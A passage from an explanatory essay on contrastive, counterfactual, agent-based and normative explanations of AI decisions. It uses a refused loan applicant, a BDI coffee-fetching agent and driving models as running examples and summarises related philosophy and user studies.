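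Lipton thinks people often use another case as a stand-in for a question about their own, which would explain why Ana asks about Ben when she cares about her own refusal. She wants to know what would have been different if the lender had approved her, but that question is too vague to answer. She might have earned more or missed fewer payments, or the lender might have set a lower threshold. Choosing Ben as the foil holds fixed everything he and Ana have in common, including their income, and leaves only the payments to explain the different decisions. Choosing Cara holds the payments fixed instead. A foil also holds fixed similarities the questioner doesn't know about, which is useful to someone who has never seen the formula.

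### Whether "rather than" means more than "and not"

Dennis Temple objected in 1988 that none of this is necessary. In his view, "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about two facts. If only one runner can win a race, for example, we could explain why Johnson won and then point out that this ruled out anyone else winning.

Lipton has two replies. First, many contrasts are between things that could both have happened. Smith's paresis did not protect Jones, so explaining Smith's illness does not explain Jones's health. Second, changing the foil can change the answer even when the two things could not both have happened. If Johnson runs unusually well at high altitude and Christie doesn't, the altitude of the track explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also good at altitude. If explaining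 Johnson's victory were enough, the same explanation would work for both rivals.

Temple's supporters could accept the first reply and explain both facts separately. For Ana and Ben, that would mean giving two sums, 8 − 6 = 2 and 8 − 3 = 5, and the threshold of 5. This explains both decisions completely, but it includes the applicants' incomes, which are identical and so don't explain the difference. The contrastive answer, that Ana has missed one more payment, is much shorter and leaves her to take the rest for granted. Lipton gives a practical reason for preferring such answers. If a car is belching black smoke, many causes of the smoke also help make the car run, so a driver who removed one of them might stop the engine. Explaining why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to locate the fault.

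The dispute has continued. Gijsbers (2018) discusses later philosophers who, like Temple, analyse contrasts in non-contrastive terms. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, surveys the view that all scientific explanations are contrastive, the view that none are, and a compatibilist view that the two sides disagree only about language. Who is right seems to matter little to a lender. Even if "rather than" is only shorthand for "and not", the lender still needs a rule for leaving out Ana's income when she asks about Ben.

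### Miller's definition

Miller turned the Difference Condition into a definition that a program could apply, using the structural causal models of Halpern and Pearl. He distinguishes hypothetical foils, such as the approval that Ana did not get, from real comparison cases, such as Ben's approval. A contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variable or variables. For a hypothetical foil, with the conditions as McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, set them out, the pair must meet five requirements:

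- the actual value is a cause of the fact, or part of one (CC1);
- the foil did not occur (CC2);
- after some intervention on the model, the alternative value would be a cause of the foil, or part of one (CC3);
- the two values differ (CC4); and
- the pair leaves out nothing that could be added without breaking the other conditions (CC5).

CC4 comes from Lipton. "Two missed payments rather than one" meets all five requirements for Ana's refusal, and so does "€40,000 rather than €55,000". When the foil is a real case, the alternative values come from that case instead of from an imagined intervention. Ben's income is also €40,000, so it fails the requirement that the values differ, but he missed only one payment, which meets it.

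The requirements also allow some strange answers. Dev got the loan with three missed payments and would have been refused with four, so missing only three counts as a cause of his approval. If we imagine Ana with Dev's income and record, "two missed payments rather than three" therefore satisfies the definition, although a third missed payment could only have hurt her. An alternative value can meet all five requirements without improving Ana's own application. Swapping values one at a time, as above, would exclude this answer.

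Miller then defines a contrastive explanation by adding the listener's knowledge, as Halpern and Pearl did for ordinary explanations. The listener must be certain that the fact occurred and the foil did not. In every situation the listener considers possible in which the actual value holds, the pair must be a contrastive cause, though it may include parts that are redundant in that situation. It must not be possible to remove any part of the pair and still meet this condition, and the listener must not already know either half. This last requirement causes the same difficulty as in Halpern and Pearl's definition. Ana knows her own record, so by this definition "two missed payments rather than one" explains nothing to her.

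McAreavey and Liu found worse problems. In one of their examples, a forest fire starts if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where there is spilled benzine. The listener knows that lightning struck, and also that nobody dropped a match unless there was benzine. Miller's definition yields four explanations of why there was a fire rather than no fire:

- someone dropped a match rather than not dropping one;
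- nobody dropped a match rather than someone dropping one;
- there was benzine rather than none; and
- there was no benzine rather than some.

The second and fourth are absurd, and the lightning is missing altogether.

The fault lies in the definition of ordinary explanation that Miller started from. McAreavey and Liu show that his definition of contrastive explanation is equivalent to a simple recipe when the fact and the foil cannot both occur. The recipe pairs part of an explanation of the fact with part of an explanation of the foil. Both parts contain the same variables but give them different values, and they include as many such variables as possible. The recipe can use any definition of ordinary explanation. McAreavey and Liu try Halpern's 2016 version, which requires the cited facts to guarantee the outcome, and a further revision by the philosopher Jan Borner.

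With Halpern's version, the lightning and the match both explain the fire, and the absurd answers disappear. With Borner's, the lightning is an actual explanation, while the match and the benzine are potential ones, meaning the listener isn't sure they were there. Both repaired versions still allow "there was a fire" to explain why there was a fire rather than none, so a program using either would need another rule to stop an outcome from explaining itself.

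### Counterfactual explanations and how to compute them

When Ana asks "why me and not Ben?", she has chosen Ben's case as the foil and wants to know what made the difference. In a counterfactual explanation, the foil is always a different output from the same model, and the altered application need not resemble any real applicant's. "With an income of €55,000 you would have got the loan" is a correct counterfactual explanation of Ana's refusal, but it does not answer her question about Ben.

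Wachter and colleagues derive their version from a theory of knowledge rather than a theory of causes. The theory holds that someone who knows a fact would not have believed it had it been false. They adapt this to "if q were false, S would not believe p", which makes q an explanation of why S believes p. Such an explanation can be correct even if the belief is silly. In their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The trust depends on the person's star sign, but this doesn't imply that star signs affect honesty. In a counterfactual explanation of a credit decision, the model's output takes the place of the belief.

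To find such an explanation, a program looks for an altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises large changes. The program solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time to increase the penalty for a miss, until the output is close enough to y′. It can run the search from several random starting points, so it may find several different answers.

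The result depends heavily on d. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a person's value for input k and the median value. Changes therefore count for less in an input that varies a lot from person to person.

For Ana, the output is her points and the target is 5. Suppose the typical deviation is €10,000 for income and one for missed payments. Raising her income to €55,000 is a change of 1.5 typical deviations and removing one missed payment is a change of 1, so the program reports the missed payment. If incomes varied twice as much, the raise would be a change of 0.75, and the program would report the raise instead. Ana, the formula and the decision would be the same, but she would get a different explanation because other people's incomes were more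 unequal.

This formula adds up absolute differences, which favours changing only a few inputs. The more familiar squared distance spreads the change over all of them. With income measured in units of €10,000 and missed payments in units of one, it would give Ana an income of about €44,600 and 1.3 missed payments, which adds up to 5 points, but no applicant can have 1.3 missed payments.

Wachter and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the law school admission test (LSAT). They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. For a black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28, the squared distance gave a race of −0.3, although the data coded race only as 0 for white or 1 for black. When they allowed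 only 0 and 1, the program changed the student's race to white and raised the grade average to 5.3, which is outside the normal range. With the formula above, it kept the grade average at 3.3 and reported that the student would have needed to be white and to have an LSAT score of 33.5.

The closest altered input can also be useless even when it is not obviously impossible. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers already use almost the same calculation to fool image classifiers, by finding tiny changes to a picture that make the program label it as something else. People can hardly see these changes, so reporting them would explain very little. Limiting each input to sensible values helps with loan applications, but Wachter and colleagues concede that images would first require a better description of what makes an image realistic.

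### Many true answers and no principal cause

A common objection is that a decision has many counterfactual explanations, all of them true. Even Ana has more than two, since €70,000 and three missed payments would also have got her the loan. Having many explanations becomes an advantage if people are offered a varied set, as Wachter and colleagues prefer, because a single explanation might mention only facts that are correct and unalterable, even though something else could have been changed. This works well for a model with two inputs, but with twenty, a complete list would be too long to read and someone would again have to choose from it. McAreavey and Liu report that surveys had counted more than 350 papers on counterfactual explanations, but that the measures for choosing among explanations often have little theoretical or empirical support.

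Critics also object that the reported change need not identify the principal cause. Someone who hears "with €55,000 you would have got the loan" may well conclude that income was the main reason for the refusal. One can reply that Ana's refusal had no main reason, because changing either of her two facts would have reversed it. Asking for the main reason makes more sense once there is a foil, since the missed payments are decisive when she is compared with Ben, and her income is decisive when she is compared with Cara. This reply seems right but incomplete. The template that Wachter and colleagues propose begins by stating that the model returned the score "because" certain inputs had certain values, and listeners can understandably take that as the reason.

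The smallest change may not correspond to an actual cause. Minimising the squared distance changed both of Ana's inputs, although changing either one would have been enough. The two changes together therefore don't correspond to an actual cause, which must have no unnecessary parts. Favouring changes to fewer inputs makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two small changes can still add up to a shorter distance than one large change.

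Leaving a cause out is more serious when the cause is race or sex. If the closest altered input changes someone's race, the decision depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that the decision may still have depended on race even if that input leaves race unchanged. In their law school example, the explanations for the two black students changed their race, while those for the three white students mentioned only the LSAT. All five predictions came from the same network, so a white student who read only their own explanation could easily think that the network did not use race. To detect systematic bias, they recommend statistical analysis of many decisions over explanations of individual ones.

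The calculation also treats the inputs as independent, although a higher income might have prevented one of Ana's missed payments. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also argue that people can use these explanations to check their data for mistakes. The second argument is good for finding errors, because correcting a payment that a clerk wrongly recorded as missed would not change Ana's income, but it is much weaker for advising her on what to do next.

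### Who picks the foil

Whoever picks the foil can influence the answer, much as a lender can by choosing the reference group for SHAP. Comparing Ana with Cara leaves the penalty for missed payments out of the answer, and comparing her with Ben leaves out income, though both answers would be true. Developers can influence counterfactual explanations in a similar way, since they decide which inputs the program may change and how to measure the distance.

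The lender can still use contrastive explanations. A lender that cites one cause without naming a foil has also selected that cause, and Ana has less chance to notice. If the lender states its comparison, Ana can reject it and ask again if she meant a different one.

Letting Ana choose the foil herself would be better still, but she probably does not know who else applied, and the lender may not want to show her Ben's payment record. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) argues for interactive methods that let the people involved question a system and discuss its decisions. It describes simplified models as a "do it yourself kit" that lets a practitioner ask what would happen if the data were different, or search for contrastive explanations, without outside help. Ana's lender could avoid the errors of a simplified model by letting her enter different figures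 into the real formula.

Even such a tool would not let her ask about every foil. Suppose a second lender uses the same formula with a penalty of only 1.5 points per missed payment, and therefore approves her. If she asks the first lender why it refused her when the second did not, her income and record cannot be the answer, because they are the same in both cases. By the Difference Condition, the explanation is the first lender's higher penalty. A tool that accepts only changes to the application cannot give that answer, because it holds the penalty fixed.

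## Explaining an autonomous agent's action by its goals, beliefs and preferences

A robot that takes the stairs could usually have taken the lift in the same situation, whereas Ana's lender could have approved her only if her application or the formula had been different. Someone who asks why the robot took the stairs may want to know its goal, what information it had, and why it preferred the stairs. People mostly explain one another's actions in these terms. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Álvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) cites the psychologist Bertram Malle's finding that about three in four explanations of intentional actions give the actor's reasons.

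An agent's action may also make sense only as part of something longer. Fetching a staff card achieves nothing unless the agent later uses it to open a door. Langley and colleagues think it is far harder to account for extended activity than to explain individual choices as they arise, as a recommender system does. They imagine a military robot that returns from a mission, gives its supervisor a summary and then answers questions about it. Besides the four abilities they require of an explainable agent, they list three things it must contain:

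- a way of representing activities and plans, and also the choices it faced and the criteria it used;
- an episodic memory, which records the options it considered, what it did, and the unexpected events that made it change its plan; and
- a way of interpreting a question, finding the relevant part of that memory and reporting it in terms people understand.

The memory matters more for an agent than for a classifier because nobody can rerun the mission, whereas a developer can rerun Ana's formula on altered inputs whenever someone asks about her refusal.

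### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store some of this information because they need it to act. The design follows the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. An agent's beliefs are its stored statements about the current situation, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. A programmer writes a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari) adapts an example of a household robot with a plan that applies when the owner should have a beer, the robot is at the fridge and the fridge has no beer. The plan's only step is to order five more. When a goal comes up, the agent finds the plans for it, discards those whose conditions its beliefs do not satisfy, and commits to one of the rest. Steps can set further goals, which the agent handles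 in the same way.

A goal-plan tree shows such a library as a diagram, with goals at the top and actions at the tips. Some goals require the agent to do everything below them, and others require it to choose one option. The standard example comes from Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?* An agent that wants coffee can choose

- kitchen coffee, which is free but poor: get a staff card (its own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen and get the coffee;
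- office coffee, which is free and decent, but available only if a colleague called Ann is in her office; or
- shop coffee, which is good but expensive, and requires money.

Suppose Ann is out, both cards are available and the agent has money. It gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there.

### Why did you get your own card?

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives an algorithm for answering this question from the tree and a record of what the agent did. For a full answer, the algorithm collects three kinds of factor.

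The algorithm first moves up the tree from the action and collects the agent's desires. It skips any goal that merely offers a choice, since "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee". It then collects the beliefs that made the action possible and those that ruled out other options. The first group includes the preconditions of earlier actions, unless a previous step was certain to bring them about. For example, an agent that walked to a shop need not mention being there when it explains its purchase. Finally, for each option that was open but not taken, the algorithm adds a preference for the chosen option, which Winikoff calls a valuing.

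The full answer has six factors. If the questioner asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, only two remain:

| Factor | Type | In the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee. | desire | No, because either card would have served this goal. |
| A staff card was available. | belief | No, because this was a condition for kitchen coffee with either card. |
| Ann was not in her office. | belief | No, because this concerns the earlier choice of where to get coffee. |
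| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | preference | No, for the same reason. |
| It had its own card. | belief | Yes. |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's. | preference | Yes. |

To get from six to two, the algorithm finds the lowest goal that the fact and the foil share, which here is getting a staff card. It drops the desires and conditions that apply to both, and the factors that settled choices higher up. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about this action found the earlier ones unsurprising.

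This resembles Lipton's Difference Condition, but the algorithm selects factors mainly by their position in the tree, which does not always identify the ones that make the difference. Suppose the question is why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop. The fact and the foil now diverge at the top of the tree, so Winikoff's rules keep all six factors, including Ann's absence. But Ann's absence ruled out only her office and did not favour the kitchen over the shop. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, presents a later, stricter framework that keeps only the beliefs and preferences about alternatives that are relevant to the foil.

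If the questioner doesn't state a foil, Winikoff's algorithm treats each other action that the agent could have taken at that point as the first step of an alternative option. It works out the contrastive answer for each option and combines them, leaving out a factor only if none of those answers includes it. The combined answer therefore won't omit what the questioner wanted to know, but it may be no shorter than the full one. If the question is why the agent chose its own card, the possible foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The answer for the shop contains all six factors, so the combined answer is as long as the full one.

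The tree also can't show what would have happened with the other card, though it can show that the agent preferred its own. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) argue that when a system works out its own plans, answering "why A rather than B?" usually requires generating a hypothetical plan that includes B and leaves out A, so that the person can compare the two plans. This takes more computing than reading a tree, but it can show, for example, that the alternative would have been slower or would have failed at a later step.

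### Shorter answers, and what people made of them

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive answers are than full ones by generating 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 goals and actions. For every action in each tree, he compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for every possible foil. Once full answers had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became. Two ready-made trees, for controlling a lift and planning deliveries, also gave much shorter contrastive answers. These comparisons all used a stated foil, so they don't show that an answer stays short when the questioner doesn't give a foil.

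He then tested the explanations in an online survey. Of 161 responses, he analysed 104, having excluded people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each person read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. The median trust scores, out of 5, were:

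| System | Contrastive explanation | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

For both systems, people trusted contrastive explanations significantly more than full ones. Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. The paper reports the two medians for full explanations in opposite orders in two passages.

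In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were also less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and in the other, the drone had a low battery and flew to a charging station. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. A typical full explanation was that the robot had mixed the ingredients by hand because it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive version mentioned only that it had no mixer.

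An inconsistency in the full explanation might also have contributed to the drone's results. In the last two drone scenarios, as printed in the paper's supplement, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation cites a task of guiding the responder. The contrastive explanation doesn't mention that task. Readers who noticed the mismatch had good reason to trust the full explanation less, regardless of its length.

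When all participants compared the two kinds directly, their preferences varied by scenario. They preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations in the first two pancake scenarios, full explanations in the spatula and charging scenarios, and neither in the last two. They may have preferred full explanations where the contrastive ones left out what they wanted to know. In the spatula scenario, the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", which answers someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment would want to know that the first side was ready, and only the full explanation included that. The charging scenario seems to have the same problem. The contrastive explanation was that the drone had flown to the station instead of charging because it was not yet at the station. But the drone had just accepted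 a request to guide a responder, so most people would probably ask why it flew off to charge instead. Only the full explanation mentioned the reason, which was the low battery.

These results support Winikoff's recommendation to let the user state the foil. They also fit an earlier survey in Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, which found evidence that single-factor explanations are too short and that people particularly like explanations that include preferences. In Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (2022), the agent and the questioner instead gradually reveal to each other what they think happened. The questioner doesn't need to know at the start which alternative to ask about, but finding the point of disagreement may take many questions.

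### Explaining what a car did

Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, showed 101 people sequences of pictures of a self-driving car in 24 traffic scenarios, with explanations written by hand. Each of four groups got a different kind of explanation. "What" explanations only described the car's action, "why" explanations gave reasons for it, "why not" explanations gave reasons for not doing something else, and "what if" explanations stated what an alternative would have led to. Everyone then took a 30-question quiz about new scenes. Ten questions asked who had or had not broken a traffic rule, ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which statement best fitted the scene.

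The "why not" group had the highest average score, 20.2, against 17.8 for "why", 16.1 for "what" and 15.5 for "what if". Omeiza reports no significant difference between "why not" and "why" on the quiz as a whole, so contrast did not clearly improve people's general understanding. But the "why not" group did significantly better than all the others at working out who had broken the rules. Contrast also helped people predict the car's next action, which is the test Langley and colleagues proposed for explainable agents. Yet people rated the plain "why" explanations higher, at 3.83 out of 5 against 3.34. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues report in *Towards Accountability*, their published account of the study, that the kind of explanation matters mostly in emergencies and collisions.

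It is uncertain how much of this is due to contrast. For near misses and collisions, Omeiza's template for "why not" explanations required stating the traffic rule emphatically, while the "why" template required mentioning the offence. In one near miss, the "why not" explanation was that the car could not continue because a vehicle from a side road had blocked its path, followed by the rule that vehicles on side roads must yield. Reading the rule stated explicitly might well help people spot who broke it, with or without a contrast.

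Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain a vehicle's behaviour in 14 scenarios and 382 others to rate the explanations. The raters preferred explanations by purpose to counterfactual ones, and they tended to find an explanation better and more trustworthy the more it seemed to them to cite a purpose. Explainers referred to mental states as often for self-driving cars as for human drivers.

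This result differs from those of earlier experiments on simpler systems. When a program decided whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations ("if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit") than with causal ones. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a sufficiently complex system as an agent and then expect to hear about its purpose. If a car stops for pedestrians, the usual counterfactual changes the cause (if they had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped), while an explanation by purpose changes the action (if the car had not stopped, it would have hit them). The experiment asked for counterfactuals that change the cause, so we can learn little from their poor ratings about explanations that change the action.

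Purposes may also be more useful for prediction. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed. A passenger who knows where the car is going can therefore anticipate what it will do in situations the explanation didn't cover.

### Where the beliefs and goals come from

The words "belief" and "goal" at least refer to something in a BDI agent's program, whereas the way people talk about cars doesn't show that cars have either. If the coffee agent reports that it did not go to Ann's office because she was out, a developer can check the log. The explanation is true if the program stored the statement that Ann was out and that statement ruled out the office plan, and false otherwise. *AgentSpeaX* makes this check more exact by computing explanations from time-stamped records of the plans an agent carried out. Winikoff's tree has no times, which is a problem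 when an agent repeats an action. If a cleaning robot has picked up rubbish ten times, it has to identify which occasion the question is about.

*Ex-Plan* also works from a log. To explain why the household robot ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge, it finds the plan that led to the order and the most similar plan that would have led to getting a beer from the fridge. It then picks out the conditions that only the second plan required. The only such condition here is that the fridge contains beer, so the program searches back through the log for the moment when the robot recorded that the fridge had none. This answer is faithful, but a faithful answer can still explain little. In another of Davies and Esfandiari's tests, a car turned left rather than right at a junction. Their method picks out the fact that "right" was no longer the stored choice of route, which is a nearly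 circular explanation. The informative cause is a traffic report that arrived earlier, and someone has to follow the log further back to find it.

Preferences are more doubtful than beliefs, even in agents of this kind. When the agent takes its own card although the other was available, Winikoff's basic algorithm infers that the agent preferred its own. But if the program simply tries plans in the order the programmer listed them, "I preferred my own card" only restates the choice. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that their method cannot always determine why the agent chose one of several possible plans unless the log records how it chose. Winikoff notes that programmers can add information about value to the tree. If the tree records that kitchen coffee is free and shop coffee is expensive, and the agent uses this to choose, the preference does help explain the choice.

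One can also doubt whether a stored statement is a belief. If a programmer renamed "AnnInOffice" as "B17", the agent would behave exactly as before, so the label cannot be what makes the statement about Ann. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) raises this problem with an invented mortgage applicant, Lucie, whom a neural network gives a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and what 13,483, a number in the middle of the network, indicates about her. The bank replies that the second number means nothing by itself. Cappelen and Dever argue that we should look for meaning outside the system, for instance in the history that connects its states to the world. On a view like this, B17 could be about Ann because a sensor at her office door sets it and the agent uses it to decide whether to go there. That seems enough for the explanation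 to be true, even if the agent isn't conscious.

Many systems contain no explicit statements of beliefs and goals, so observers can only ascribe them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do this for agents whose workings are hidden. They use a record of an agent's behaviour to build a graph of the situations it encounters and which ones follow which. They then score each situation by how strongly the agent intends to fulfil a given desire, such as keeping a pole from falling over. Each situation's score is the average of the scores of the situations that follow it, so it reflects how reliably the agent's behaviour leads to the desired result. They can use these scores to explain what the agent intends to do, how it will do it, and when it has an intention at all.

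Ascribing beliefs and desires to a system can predict its behaviour well, and Dennett thinks this justifies the practice. One could say that the formula Ana's lender used wanted to avoid losses and believed she would default. This would correctly predict many of its refusals, although the formula contains only two weights and a threshold, and nothing about losses or defaults. But different desires can fit the same behaviour. If the staff had set the penalty for missed payments to keep out the residents of one district, the refusals would be the same, but the ascribed desire would be the wrong explanation of why the formula existed. An ascribed goal is therefore best presented as a summary of what a system tends to do, and is misleading when presented as the cause of a particular decision.

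### Driving models that state their reasons

Some newer driving systems, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, write a reason such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then plan a path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish text that improves the driving from text that reflects how the model chose its action. On their strictest definition of the second kind, the action must depend on the images only through the text. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text, the car must turn right, even if that doesn't fit the images. Text that fits the scene and the action is necessary but not sufficient, because the model might choose the action without using the text and still produce text that matches it.

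In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much a driving model's reasoning text affects its planned path by editing that text in four models. They measured how far each edit moved the path, subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the text's meaning moved the path on average only 3% as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved it about 16% as far. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to changes in meaning, at 14% to 19%.

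They also checked whether the unedited text described the path correctly. When AutoVLA's text mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes, compared with 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5. Some of the mismatches may come from the measure, since a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right. AutoVLA's text matched its driving best, even though its driving hardly depended on what the text said. A passenger who compared AutoVLA's stated reasons with its turns would find them convincing, but the reasons would mostly describe a decision that the model reached in some other way.

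Machines may still have reasons of their own. The coffee agent has something that plays the role of a motivating reason. Its stored goal and its stored belief about the card together led it to fetch the card, and without either it would have done something else. The goal came from a programmer, but people also get many of their goals from employers and parents, and they still act for reasons. A better objection to saying that the agent has its own reasons is that it cannot ask whether the goal is worth pursuing or whether a consideration it was never programmed to use should count. *CARE Drive* (2026) proposes a relevant test, which compares a driving model's decisions with and without human reasons such as safety and fairness in its instructions. A model that changes its decision is responding to a reason, but only to one that somebody has pointed out to it.

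Having a reason does not make an action right either. Suppose the coffee agent had preferred a colleague's card and taken it without asking. It could truthfully report its goal, its belief that the card was available and its preference, but the colleague could still object that the agent had no right to take the card.

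## Normative explanations: what makes a decision right or permitted

The colleague who objects that the coffee agent had no right to take her card wants a justification. That justification would have to give a reason in favour of taking the card and show that it outweighs the reasons against.

### Reasons that justify, motivate and explain

People use the word "reason" to mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes them using the case of Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into believing she is unfaithful.

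- Othello has no normative reason, because no fact counts in favour of killing her.
- His motivating reason, the consideration on which he acts, is that Desdemona has been unfaithful, which is false.
- An explanatory reason is a fact that explains the action. One such fact is that Othello believed Iago, and another is that he was jealous. His jealousy did not motivate him in the sense used here, because he did not treat it as a point in favour of killing her.

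We can therefore fully explain the murder without justifying it. More detail about Othello's state of mind would improve the explanation, but the murder would be just as wrong.

One fact can be a reason in more than one of these senses. If a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, that fact favours the tax, and it may also be what moves a government to introduce it. But the government might instead act to benefit those of its members who have invested in a low-sugar drinks company. (Whether it could then still justify the tax by citing obesity is a separate question.)

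Normative reasons do not require anyone to have a motive. The formula that refused Ana a loan has no motives, but if she probably can't repay, that fact counts against lending to her, whatever process produced the refusal.

### What counts for and against, and what is right overall

A joke may be funny and also embarrass someone, so there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to. Philosophers call these pro tanto or contributory reasons, and distinguish them from the overall verdict, which takes them all into account. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) illustrates the distinction with someone who can either save a drowning child or keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise still counts in favour of dinner, which may be why the rescuer feels the need to apologise to the friend.

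We explain why an act is right overall by citing the reasons for and against it, but we need a moral theory to explain why a fact is a reason at all. Suppose someone ought to donate to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept that reason, but the utilitarian might add that the deaths are a bad consequence, and the Kantian that ignoring the people dying fails to respect their dignity. Similarly, a lender and a consumer group might agree that a probable default counts against giving Ana a loan, the lender because defaults cost it money and the consumer group because a default would harm Ana.

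A formula that adds and subtracts points, like the one that gave Ana 8 points for lending and 6 against, does not necessarily weigh reasons. It can subtract points for things that are no reason to refuse anyone, such as a surname. It also gives a missed payment the same weight in every case, while the importance of a reason can depend on the situation. Knoks and Slavkovik raise this second objection to a design for learning agents that ranks the agent's values in a fixed order. A child's welfare outweighs a dinner promise when the child is drowning, but perhaps not when the child is bored.

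### The act, the belief behind it and the person responsible

Suppose again that one of Ana's missed payments is a clerical error and the lender had no way of knowing this. By the lender's own rules, the refusal was wrong, because her true record gives her 5 points. The lender's belief that she had missed two payments may still have been justified, if such records are usually accurate. The lender may also have an excuse. As the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out, someone who justifies an act tries to show that it was right, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but argues that they deserve less blame or none.

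In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a host serves his guests a cake without knowing it is poisoned. Objectivists think that what he has reason to do depends only on the facts, so he did the wrong thing but may have an excuse. Perspectivists think it depends partly on what he knows and believes, so he may have been justified.

The objectivist description seems more useful for handling complaints. If the lender tells Ana that it was justified in refusing her because it relied on her record, it seems to imply that nothing needs correcting. If it says instead that the refusal was wrong but not its fault, it admits that something does.

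The distinction also counts against a claim in *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) that the people responsible for an unjustified algorithmic decision are blameworthy. Those people may have had good evidence for a false belief.

Sometimes a justification is good except for the belief it relies on. In another example from Babic and colleagues, a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and, as a result, refuses black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may be sicker. But if the hospital more often fails to recognise serious illness in black patients, it isn't treating the sickest first, although it thinks it is. Debating whether the sickest should come first would not uncover this mistake.

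### Justified by which standard?

For Babic and colleagues, a reason for acting is good if it meets a standard, and the same reason can meet one standard and fail another. In their example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it. This is an effective way to find out whether he has the disease, but it is a poor choice morally because it puts other people at risk and his doctor could have done the test.

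Ana's lender could appeal to several standards:

| Standard | How the lender might justify the refusal | How Ana might reply |
|---|---|---|
| The law | It used only information that the law allows. | The law also required it to check that the information was correct. |
| The lender's rules | She had 2 points, and the rules require 5. | One missed payment is an error, so she had 5. |
| Her own interests | A loan she could not repay would leave her worse off. | This loan would replace a more expensive one. |
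| Fairness | It applied the same formula to everyone. | The formula judges her by how other people behaved. |
| Morality more broadly | It deceived nobody and has to protect its savers. | She needs the money for urgent medical treatment. |

Ana could also reject a standard as irrelevant. She might say, for example, that she never asked the lender to look after her interests.

A lender's refusal can be lawful and follow the lender's rules but still be unfair. Philosophers disagree about whether there is an "all-things-considered" verdict that combines every standard and settles whether such a refusal was justified. If there is, the lender must weigh the unfairness against the other standards to fully justify the refusal. Otherwise, the refusal is only justified by some standards and not by others. On both views, "the decision was justified" is incomplete until the speaker names the standard.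 A lender has an incentive not to name it, because people may then hear "we followed our rules" as "we treated you fairly".

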